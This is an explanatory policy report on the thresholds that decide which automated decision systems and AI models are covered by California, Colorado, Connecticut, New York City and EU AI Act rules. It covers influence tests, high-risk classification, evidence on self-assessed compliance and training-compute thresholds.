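The draft of November 2024 was much wider. According to Kegler Brown's *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, it covered technology that executed a decision, replaced human decision-making or "substantially facilitated" it. It also had triggers that required no significant decision, such as extensive profiling of workers and students, profiling for behavioural advertising, and some uses of personal data to train these systems. In May 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency removed those triggers and changed "facilitate" to "replace". It also took insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services off the list of significant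 decisions, and excluded advertising. The agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) explains that it wanted to focus on higher-risk uses "at this time" and may revisit the definitions. The agency's chair, Jennifer Urban, described the automated decision-making rules as "cut to the bone", according to Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025).

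The California Privacy Protection Agency's cost estimates fell sharply. Its *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (August 2024) estimated that the whole package, including cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, would cost 52,326 businesses $3.5 billion in the first year, including $835 million for the ADMT rules. Privacy World reported that the May redraft would reduce first-year costs by 64% overall and ADMT costs by 83%. In its final statement, the agency estimated that 5,233 firms, or 10% of the total, would have to comply with the ADMT rules, at a cost of $448 million over ten years, or about $86,000 a firm. The estimated ten-year cost of the package fell from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion.

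The narrower influence test explains only part of the overall saving. The agency also shortened the cybersecurity audits and changed its assumption about how much security work businesses already do. It based its 10% figure on its own "knowledge and expertise" about how businesses use ADMT, not on a survey. A critique published by CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, adds that the total of 52,326 omits companies without employees in California, so 5,233 is probably too low as well. The larger gap is in the benefits, where the agency put a value only on the cybercrime that the package would prevent. Its figures therefore include what businesses save under the narrower ADMT test but not how much unfair treatment the test now misses.

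### California's employment rules and two broader bills

Another California regulator, the Civil Rights Council, kept the broader wording. Its employment regulations, in force since 1 October 2025, cover computational processes that make a decision or *facilitate* human decision-making about jobs, pay and other employment benefits. They apply the state's existing discrimination law to these tools, require employers to keep the related records for four years, and make bias testing relevant evidence in a dispute. They do not require employers to send notices or offer an opt-out. The broad wording adds relatively little burden here because discrimination was already illegal, whether or not software was involved.

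California legislators have tried to attach more demanding duties to similarly loose tests. Senate Bill 7, which supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act, covered systems that assist or replace an employer's discretionary decisions. Employers would have had to notify workers and could not have relied solely on software to discipline or dismiss anyone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, objecting that it would burden businesses using even innocuous tools. He wanted to see first how well the privacy agency's regulations worked.

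Assembly Bill 1018 is broader still. It would cover systems that make or facilitate consequential decisions in many areas, including housing, credit and health care. Developers would have to evaluate their systems, and deployers would have to offer appeals. The Assembly passed the bill in June 2025, but the Senate moved it to the inactive file in September, which left it eligible for a vote in 2026. If the Senate did not pass it before the session ended on 31 August 2026, it has lapsed.

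### One recruiter, six influence tests

Suppose software ranks 500 applicants for one job. The recruiter reads the top 20 résumés carefully, interviews five people and hires one. She never opens the other 480. The table applies the influence tests to this case, from loosest to strictest. It leaves aside which employers each law covers and when its duties begin. The loosest row includes Connecticut's Senate Bill 435, a separate proposal from 2026. The bill, *An Act Concerning Automated Decision Systems Protections for Employees* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), covers any process that "makes, assists in making or is used in the course of making" an employment decision.

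| Influence test | Where it appears | The 20 she reads | The 480 she does not read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assists or facilitates | Civil Rights Council rules, SB 7, AB 1018, Connecticut SB 435 | Covered | Covered |
| Assists and could alter the outcome | Connecticut SB 2, in the 2024 and amended 2025 versions | Covered | Covered |
| Materially influences | Colorado's 2026 act | Depends on the final rules | Covered |
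| Substantial factor that meaningfully alters the outcome | Connecticut SB 5 | Arguable | Probably covered |
| Controlling factor | Early text of Connecticut SB 2 in 2024 | Probably not covered | Probably covered |
| Replaces or substantially replaces | California privacy regulations | Not covered | Probably covered |

"Substantial factor" can fall at different points on this scale. In 2024 it meant little more than assistance, but in SB 5 it requires a change in the outcome. A company therefore cannot tell from the phrase alone whether a statute covers its software.

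The tests differ mainly in how they treat the 20 people whose résumés the recruiter read. Even California's test probably covers the other 480, because no human considered anything about them. The recruiter stopped at 20 without knowing who fell below the cut-off, so the software in effect rejected each of them. This holds even if, as an employer might argue, she chose the cut-off and she alone made the only hiring decision.

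Under SB 5, a careful employer will notify all 500 applicants, even though, with one vacancy, 499 of them would be rejected whatever the software did. If the "outcome" is who gets the job, the ranking may have altered it only for the person hired and the person who would have been hired otherwise. But that reading would make the act nearly useless, and it is hard to reconcile with the text, which lists a "ranking" as an example of a substantial factor. Employers also could not follow it, because they must send the notice before the decision, when they cannot know whose result the ranking will change.

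The 480 might not get much in California either. An employer does not have to offer an opt-out from a hiring tool if the tool works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The applicants would be entitled to a notice and, on request, an explanation, but they could still have to accept the ranking.

### Nominal reviewers and ordinary software

A strict test gives the employer a reason to put a person between the software and the decision. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, tells clients that they may use these tools without triggering California's definition and so avoid "burdensome compliance activities". The recruiter would need 24 hours to spend three minutes on each of the remaining 480 résumés, but only 80 minutes to spend ten seconds on each before confirming the software's rejection. The ten-second review does almost nothing for the applicants, but it lets the employer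 claim that a human reviewed every one of them.

That claim should fail under California's three conditions, because nobody can analyse a ranking and a résumé together in ten seconds. Proof would be difficult, as it is under Colorado's draft rules. The recruiter's training and authority are easy to document, but a regulator would need something like the software's record of how long she had each file open to judge her attention.

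A loose test removes most of this incentive, because the software still assists with the decision when a reviewer is added. Critics reply that much ordinary software assists with decisions. A manager who averages interview marks in a spreadsheet, or searches a folder of applications for "forklift licence", is using computation in hiring. ICLE, a research centre that generally favours lighter regulation, argued that a sweeping framework in California would capture routine, low-risk applications. An earlier California draft even described a business that used a spreadsheet to decide whom to promote, according to the National Law Review.

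Legislators usually respond by exempting ordinary software, but, as in Colorado's 2024 act, the exemption still depends on the influence test. SB 5 excludes spreadsheets, databases and calculators only "insofar as" they do not make or materially influence an employment decision, and California excludes them only if they do not replace human decision-making. California's rules cover the manager's average if she automatically promotes whoever comes top, but not if she weighs it against what she saw in the interviews.

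The Civil Rights Council requires a spreadsheet to be kept for four years, which costs so little that covering it unnecessarily hardly matters. A risk assessment for the same spreadsheet would waste money in nearly every case. Expensive duties therefore call for a stricter test and some way to check that human reviewers actually review the decisions.

Virginia's House Bill 2094, which Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed in March 2025, would have covered AI systems only when their output was the principal basis for a consequential decision, which puts it near California's end of the scale. Texas has no influence test. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the *intent* to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone do not prove intent. The rule does not catch ordinary spreadsheets, and an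 employer cannot avoid it by adding a nominal reviewer. But the act would not apply if the ranking software pushed older applicants into the unread 480 without anyone intending it.

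## How does the EU AI Act decide that a system is high-risk?

Under the EU AI Act, a developer (a "provider" in the Act) must determine whether its system is *high-risk* before putting it on the EU market. A system can be high-risk because of its intended use or because it is part of a regulated product. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data, document how it works and make human oversight possible. Whether US laws on automated decisions apply, by contrast, depends largely on how a company uses the software, for example on whether a recruiter reads the résumé as well as the score.

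In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Article 6 sets out the test for whether a system is high-risk. Suppose a firm sells software that detects the language of each job application and files it in a French, German or Polish folder.

### The definition of an AI system

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) note that much software, including some automated decision-making, falls outside this definition. If applicants choose their language from a menu and a fixed rule files the form, the program does not infer anything, so the Act's high-risk rules do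 not apply. A classifier trained to recognise Polish does meet the inference requirement. A spreadsheet that adds up points probably falls outside the EU Act because it does not infer, though Colorado's 2026 definition might include it.

Most of the remaining steps depend on the system's *intended purpose*, the use the developer describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. This gives developers a lot of control over the classification, which the draft guidelines try to limit. If a company presents a chatbot as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the chatbot's intended purpose. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service would not help a company whose advertisements show a recruiter ranking candidates with the product.

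### Safety components of regulated products

A system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts, or a *safety component* of one. That product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it against the legal requirements.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act's definition of "safety component" in July because the old one risked making systems high-risk "beyond what is justified". A component now has a safety function only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, performance or quality control do not have a safety function. But a component is still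 a safety component, whatever its purpose, if its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that stops lift doors from closing on a passenger would therefore probably qualify, while software that predicts which floor will be busiest probably would not.

The Omnibus also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The European Parliament had wanted a similar change for more sectors. In April the presidency of the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, replied in *Revised mandate for negotiations omnibus on AI* (2026) that such a radical change had no support in the Council. It warned that medical devices, toys and lifts would largely escape the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future.

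The language sorter is not part of any regulated product, so it can be high-risk only through the Act's list of uses.

### The listed uses

Annex III lists particular uses of AI in eight areas. A system intended for a listed use is high-risk unless an exemption applies. Similar uses that are not listed do not count. The table compares the eight areas with the decision laws in Colorado, Connecticut and California.

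| Area | Examples of listed uses | Do the three states' decision laws cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance, recognising emotions | Not as such |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components for road traffic, water, gas, heating or electricity | No |
| Education | Admissions, marking, detecting cheating | Colorado and California cover decisions about access to education |
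| Employment | Recruitment, dismissal, allocating tasks, monitoring performance | Yes, in all three, with gaps |
| Essential services | Public benefits, credit scores, life and health insurance, emergency calls | Credit in Colorado and California, benefits and insurance in Colorado |
| Law enforcement | Lie detectors, assessing evidence, predicting reoffending | No |
| Migration and borders | Assessing visa and asylum applications | No |
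| Justice and democracy | Assisting judges, influencing elections | No |

The infrastructure entry differs most from the US laws because it does not require a decision about an individual. Software that controls pressure in a gas network can hurt thousands of people if it fails, even though it does not decide who gets a job or a loan. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

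The critical infrastructure entry is narrower than its title suggests. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law-firm briefing, the draft guidelines exclude systems used only for cybersecurity and systems that do not directly protect anything. The entry therefore deals with failures of safety software, not with AI used to attack a power grid. The ability to find flaws in grid software does not make a general model high-risk, because its developer does not offer it as a safety component, and even foreseeable misuse is by definition outside a system's intended purpose. The EU's compute threshold may cover such a model instead.

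EU legislators used a wider test elsewhere in the Omnibus, one that has no equivalent in the rules for high-risk classification. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned the sale of systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban can apply to a system meant for something else if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the developer lacks adequate safeguards.

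In employment, the list covers several cases that the state laws exclude or may exclude. The European Commission's *Employment* page includes software that targets job advertisements at particular users, whereas Colorado and California exclude advertising. The page also includes a tutoring platform that suspends self-employed teachers if their score stays below four out of five for three weeks. Colorado's new act seems to leave out such teachers. The list also covers the monitoring of workers' performance, which Connecticut's law may exclude under its exception for productivity monitoring.

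Housing is the clearest gap in the Act's list of high-risk uses. A score that predicts whether a tenant will damage a flat does not match any listed use, although a score based on the tenant's debts might count as an assessment of creditworthiness. The list includes life and health insurance but not car or home insurance. Under the draft guidelines, it also excludes AI used to assess a business owner's finances when the owner personally guarantees a loan to the company.

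Annex III has no general test of how much a system influences a decision. The European Commission reasons in the draft that a human reviewer cannot change the purpose for which a developer built a system, so adding one does not take the system off the list. A résumé ranker is high-risk whether the recruiter reads all 500 résumés or only 20. This removes most of the incentive to add a nominal reviewer, and it lets the developer know whether the system is high-risk before selling it. The disadvantage is that the ranker's developer has the same duties even if every customer reviews every application properly.

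The language sorter is on the list, at least provisionally, because the employment entry covers software that analyses and filters job applications. Cuatrecasas, a law firm, notes that the draft treats analysing and filtering as a continuum when they may restrict someone's access to work.

### The exemption and the profiling rule

Article 6(3) brings back a kind of influence test as an exemption. In the European Commission's online text of *Article 6*, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The developer must show that the system meets at least one of four conditions:

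- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
- It improves the result of work a person has already finished, for example by polishing the language of a report.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by translating documents.

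Colorado's act also uses the words "materially influence", but the EU conditions concern the task for which the developer designed the system.

The language sorter fits the first condition. The Act's preamble gives document classification as an example, and the Commission's employment page lists as exempt a similar tool that organises information from CVs in a searchable database.

The exemption is never available to a system that profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data-protection law, where it means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as work performance, reliability or behaviour. The Commission applies the rule to background-check software that labels applicants "low", "medium" or "high risk". Résumé rankers and credit scores also evaluate individuals, so the profiling rule confines the exemption mostly to tools that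 handle files. The result for the sorter changes with small changes in its design or marketing:

| Version of the sorter | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule files each form by the language the applicant picked | Outside the Act's high-risk rules | It infers nothing |
| A trained classifier sends each application to a recruiter who reads that language | Listed but exempt | Narrow procedural task |
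| The firm sells the same classifier as a way to reject applications not written in German | High-risk | It filters candidates |
| The classifier is built into a system that ranks candidates | High-risk | The draft guidelines treat linked parts as one system |
| The software also grades each applicant's fluency | High-risk | It evaluates the person, which is profiling |

An employer might buy the exempt version and set it to delete everything in the Polish folder. This would change the system's intended purpose, so the employer could take on the developer's duties under Article 25. A regulator would have to find out about the setting before it could enforce those duties.

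### Is the list too wide, or the exemption too generous?

A developer that claims an exemption must write an assessment before selling the system, but no official approves the exemption in advance. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains that the assessment must cover which condition applies, why it applies, and why the system does not profile anyone. The developer must also register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment.

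In September 2023, before the Act passed, more than a hundred civil society groups, including European Digital Rights, urged legislators to remove the exemption because it let a company decide whether the law's duties applied to it. Registration partly addresses this objection by letting journalists and regulators see who has claimed an exemption. The Omnibus kept the registration duty and the wording of the exemption, but the registration form no longer includes the short summary of the developer's grounds or the list of countries where the system is sold. The public entry will still give the condition the developer relies on, but anyone who wants to know why it supposedly applies will need an authority to request the full assessment.

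Law firms that advise companies warn instead that coverage may be too broad. Osborne Clarke thinks the draft guidelines cover more AI in regulated products than businesses may have assumed, and expects the exemption to be narrower than many developers anticipate. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* concludes that the draft significantly broadens the rules in practice. Parliament and the member states partly accepted the case against broad coverage when they narrowed the definition of a safety component.

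The Commission's examples partly support the complaint. It places software that sends applicants a personalised acknowledgement email and software that schedules interviews on the list, then exempts both. Their developers would still have to write an assessment and register, although neither tool affects who gets the job. The list is over-inclusive here, but the burden is small because the exemption spares developers the expensive duties.

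The two criticisms are compatible. A cautious developer may do paperwork for an email tool while a less scrupulous one describes a CV-ranking tool as a "CV organiser", registers it as exempt and faces no follow-up. Narrower wording would help the first developer but do little to stop the second, who can be caught only if an authority checks the claim. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act.

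### How quickly can the list change?

The Commission must review the list every year, and Article 7 lets it add, modify or remove uses through a *delegated act*, a legal measure it can adopt without a new law. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, an annotated copy of the provision, a new use must belong to one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. The Commission could probably add car insurance as an essential private service. If landlords' screening tools did not fit that area, Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to add them.

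The Commission must consult experts and draft a delegated act before adopting it. The act then takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months, or both can shorten it by agreeing early not to object. According to the annotated copy, Article 7 applies from December 2027, although another article gives the Commission the power to adopt delegated acts for five years from August 2024. If the later date is right and the Commission adopted an addition on 2 December 2027, the change would normally take effect in March 2028, or in June with an extension.

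Amending the Act can take much longer. The original law took from 2021 to 2024. The Omnibus took about eight months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025, even with a deadline approaching.

Guidelines are easier to change but cannot add a use to the list. The Commission was supposed to publish its classification guidelines by 2 February 2026, but it released a draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 June. In September, its help page on infrastructure still referred to "draft Guidelines". Even a final version would not bind the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has final authority to interpret the Act.

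### The postponement

The high-risk duties for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. The technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were both late. In March, Parliament backed a delay by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on 7 May, and the Omnibus came into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline.

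The delay also widens a gap for older products. The Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant start date. Under the Omnibus, selling one unit before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model. A firm that first sells a résumé ranker in November 2027 could keep selling that version to private employers indefinitely without meeting the high-risk requirements. If the ranker is intended for public authorities, the firm has until 2 August 2030 to comply. Most vendors update their software often, and a major redesign would end the exemption, but the rule gives them a reason to keep an old design on sale.

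## What happens when companies and agencies decide for themselves whether they are covered?

Companies do not yet have to comply with Colorado's act, California's privacy rules on automated decisions or the EU's high-risk duties, so nobody has measured how those triggers perform. Two laws already in force give some indication. New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since July 2023, and California's state agencies have had to report their high-risk automated systems since 2024. Both laws leave the employer or agency to decide whether its software meets the trigger, and very few have decided that it does.

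### New York City's hiring law

Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses a covered tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check it every year for differences by race and sex. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision-making". *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) lists the three situations that count under the city's rules: the employer relies on the tool's score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by a recruiter or another test.

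Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties. The law covers an employer that gives the score 60% of the weight and the interview 40%, but not one that reverses those percentages, and applicants cannot see the percentages.

To find out how many employers had accepted that the law covered them, Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to search for audits and notices as job applicants would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites and LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers confirmed 18 published audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 had published a notice.

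The sample came largely from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so we can learn little from it about shops or warehouses. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants, as the law allows. They searched only about four months after the law took effect.

Wright and colleagues call the result for some 95% of these employers "null compliance" rather than lawbreaking, because a missing audit or notice has at least seven possible explanations. The employer may not use such a tool at all. It may use one without knowing about the law, or after deciding that the law does not apply. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have paid for an audit and chosen not to publish it. It may have emailed its notices, or posted the documents where nobody could find them. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts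 Wary Employers to Step Back* reported that some employers had stopped using these tools because of the law, so a missing notice can be a sign that the law is having an effect.

The compliance rate depends on how many employers use a covered tool, which nobody knows. The shares in the first column below are assumptions.

| Share of the 267 employers using a covered tool | Employers that owe an audit | Compliance rate if 14 published one |
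|---|---|---|
| 100% | 267 | 5% |
| 50% | 134 | 10% |
| 10% | 27 | 52% |
| About 5% | 14 | 100% |

Of the 26 employers that answered an email survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Their replies do not show how many used no such software and how many used it but gave its scores too little weight for the law to apply. One employer in the study had published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was not covered.

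The published audits may also be unusually favourable. Auditors calculate an *impact ratio*, which divides one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8, and US regulators have traditionally treated anything lower as a warning sign. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But in a companion study, auditors reported that many tools on the market score below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. Employers with poor results may reasonably fear a discrimination lawsuit more than a city fine.

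A longer search, described in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), had similar results. After hundreds of hours, the researchers had found 44 reports covering 116 audits by early November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while according to an industry report, more than 98% use applicant-tracking software. That comparison exaggerates the gap, since such software does not always score applicants and some of these companies may not hire in New York. The researchers knew of no central public collection of audits, and some employers had replaced the previous year's audit at the same web address.

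The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, then examined how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. In an audit published in December 2025, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law-firm briefing. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and flagged one compliance problem. State auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's summary.

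These were potential problems, not proven violations, and 32 companies are a tiny fraction of the city's employers. But both teams reviewed the same companies, so the difference in their findings must come from how closely they looked or how strictly they read the law.

The department had received only two complaints in two years. When the auditors made 12 test calls about the law to the city's complaint line, only three reached the right place. Better call handling would have a limited effect, because applicants who get no notice don't know they have anything to complain about. According to the Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI.

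### California's empty inventory

California's Assembly Bill 302, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2023, requires the state's Department of Technology to list every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies use, develop or buy. The law covers systems that "assist or replace human discretionary decisions" with "a legal or similarly significant effect", including decisions about housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. Because a system only has to "assist" such a decision to be covered, the law's test of how much a system must influence decisions is among the loosest.

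The California Department of Technology sent this definition to 204 agencies. Its *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) records replies from 198 of them and no high-risk systems.

Some well-known systems were missing. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) pointed out that the corrections department had used COMPAS, software that scores prisoners, for at least a decade. The employment department had used a fraud detector that paused unemployment benefits for 600,000 people in the last week of 2020.

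The definition gave agencies several possible grounds for saying they had no covered systems. A system counts only if it produces a "simplified output", such as a score, and "materially impacts" people, and each agency's information officer decides whether it meets those conditions. Unemployment benefits are not among the six areas the law names. The word "including" means that other areas can qualify, but an official could easily read the list as complete. Nobody outside the agencies knows which of these arguments they relied on, if any. Two researchers who requested the underlying data received a single spreadsheet with the word "no" beside each agency, as they recount in CalMatters' *Why California's AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* (2026).

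The second report, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), published in June, lists six systems in use. Three, including COMPAS, assess prisoners and people on parole. The others are an exam monitor and a detector of AI-written essays at California State University, and an unemployment fraud detector. Some of them have serious consequences. For example, the corrections department bars anyone with the top score on one risk scale from its community re-entry programmes. The agencies answered differently in the two years, even though the statutory definition and the use of COMPAS had not changed.

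The department attributes the higher count to closer questioning, according to KPBS, but its inventory describes interviews only with agencies that had already reported a high-risk system. Six agencies later withdrew seven systems, and most of the withdrawals look right. One was a tool for broad traffic research, and another was cybersecurity software. This procedure is good at removing harmless systems from the list, but it cannot find high-risk systems at agencies that reported none, unless those agencies change their minds and submit late additions.

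The two researchers believe two systems are still missing from the inventory. One assesses disabled people's need for home care and has led to cuts in their services. The other predicts the health risks of patients in Medi-Cal, the state's insurance programme for people on low incomes. The inventory does include an unfinished tool for checking whether cannabis packaging appeals to children.

New York City's oversight of its own AI use has a similar weakness. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reported in September that state auditors had criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use.

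### How unclear is the EU's test?

The New York and California figures can't show whether companies and agencies were honestly confused about the law or interpreted it to suit themselves. Research on the EU AI Act gives a better idea of the confusion, because outsiders classified the systems.

appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) applied the draft versions of the law to AI systems that businesses use for tasks such as recruitment. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not decide about the remaining 40%. The true high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024), which includes the results, puts the sample at 106 systems, so the undecided group was about 42. Most came from industry, and the researchers did not apply the exemption for low-risk uses that is now in Article 6(3), according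 to the institute's notes on the *Risk Classification Database*.

The appliedAI Institute for Europe has since studied the final text. Its *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* collected descriptions of 2,451 uses of AI from the websites of 628 German start-ups. Five language models voted on the risk class of each use, and two people reviewed the results. The study could not classify 69 start-ups (11%). It classified 142 of the other 559 (25.4%) as high-risk.

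The institute contrasts this with the European Commission's 2021 estimate that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk, and concludes that the burden on start-ups is greater than expected. But the Commission's estimate was a share of applications, while the study classed each start-up by its riskiest product, and the average start-up had about four. If each product independently had a 7% chance of being high-risk, which is within the Commission's range, about 25% of start-ups with four products would have at least one high-risk product. One company's products tend to resemble each other, so the real share of high-risk products is probably above 7%, but the study does not show that the Commission was wrong. The institute also did not account for the Article 6(3) exemption, which would lower the count.

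The drop in undecided cases from 40% to 11% is hard to interpret too. The final law may be clearer, but the samples differ, and the reviewers settled on the "most reasonable" class when they disagreed with the models or each other.

Companies know more about their own products than their websites show, but they also find the test difficult. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) tested an online questionnaire based on the final Act with 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven worked through it under observation, and 67 used it alone. Of the 67, 21 had difficulty with particular questions. Nine mentioned the question about EU product laws, which asks whether an outside body must assess the product. The researchers did not measure how often people reached the right answer, and no participant was making a binding decision for the company.

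### Why missing systems stay missing

Uncertainty alone would lead some organisations to conclude wrongly that they are covered and others that they are exempt, but the cost of compliance makes wrongly claiming exemption more likely. The institute quotes an estimate that a firm with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to make one product comply with the EU Act. A founder with a borderline product has a strong reason to favour the reading of the law that avoids this expense.

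Penalties can offset that incentive only if someone is likely to impose them. Local Law 144 allows fines of up to $1,500 a day for a violation, or $547,500 a year. If a bias audit cost $15,000, an employer that cared only about money would skip it unless it saw at least a 2.7% chance of paying the full year's fine. With two complaints in two years, few employers had reason to think the chance was that high.

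California's first inventory suggests that the burden of compliance is only part of the explanation, because agencies had to do little more than describe each system. Embarrassment, haste or one official's narrow reading may have been enough for an agency to misclassify a system. Lighter duties therefore do not guarantee honest or careful classification.

When an agency wrongly counts a system as covered, the mistake tends to come to light, as it did with California's traffic tool, but a system the agency leaves out draws no attention. A precise numerical threshold would leave much less room for interpretation, though a regulator may still have to rely on the developer's own figure, as with training compute.

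### Remedies and the evidence for them

*Guidance* is the mildest remedy. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) describes the European Commission's draft guidelines, which give examples of high-risk systems in various sectors. Schnitzer and colleagues found that their participants opened definitions and examples more often than any other help, so guidance like this probably reduces honest mistakes. It does little to stop a company from misclassifying its system when that suits it.

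Registration and documented self-assessment make a company put on record whether it thinks it is covered. The EU will require both from developers who claim the Article 6(3) exemption, but there is no evidence yet on how well this works. A developer who decides that its product does not match any listed use will not have to register. New York has the same gap, since an employer that considers itself outside the law does not have to tell anyone.

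California requires agencies to state in writing when they have no covered systems, but its first inventory showed that this statement is worth little without an explanation. The seven withdrawn systems are more encouraging because the agency had to give reasons for each one, and the department published them, so outsiders can judge whether they hold up. Requiring 182 agencies to explain briefly why each piece of software isn't covered would be expensive, but they could limit the explanations to programs that score or rank people.

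*Presumptions of coverage* put the burden on the company to prove that it is not covered. Colorado's draft rules include one, but it too is untested. A presumption helps only once someone has opened a case. Wright and colleagues would go further and cover any hiring system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. This would end disputes over how much weight the score carries, but it would also require audits from employers who barely look at it.

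The best evidence is for independent checking, since a second review of the same 32 New York companies raised the number of suspected problems from one to at least 17. The city's department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which include more proactive reviews. But Wright and colleagues point out that Local Law 144 does not let the department investigate on its own initiative or demand internal records. Unless the City Council changes that, the department may be able to check more carefully what employers publish but still have no way to find the tools they never disclosed.

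## How do compute thresholds work, and where did the numbers come from?

The EU, South Korea and several US states impose duties on developers of general models once training compute exceeds a fixed threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations. A company about to train a large AI model can largely determine whether it will be covered by multiplying a few numbers. By contrast, an employer in New York City has to work out how much weight its recruiters give a score to know whether Local Law 144 covers its hiring software. But the compute laws don't all count the same operations, so a model can be above a threshold under one counting rule and below it under another.

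### Why lawmakers chose training compute

The most important reason for using compute is that it has tracked capability. Researchers have found *scaling laws*, regular patterns in which a model's prediction errors shrink as its developer uses more operations in training. Models with smaller errors tend to do better at practical tasks. Heim and Koessler argue that this makes a compute threshold hard to dodge, because a developer who cuts operations to stay under it will generally end up with a weaker model. A benchmark threshold would be easier to dodge, since a developer could lower one test score without making the model much less capable.

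Training is also expensive, so a high threshold spares most small companies and universities. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a final training run would cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. They assumed a low rental price and left out salaries and earlier experiments, so the actual cost would be higher.

Because developers estimate compute before training, a law can also impose duties before the model exists. In the EU, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10^25 threshold, even if training has not begun.

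### Estimating the number

For most language models, a simple approximation is close enough:

**C ≈ 6 × N × D**

*C* is training compute in FLOP, *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, and *N* is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) that the model uses for each token. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how the parameter should change takes about four more.

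Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the EU's line and well under half of California's.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released later that year, has 671 billion parameters but sends each token through only 37 billion of them. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

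6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

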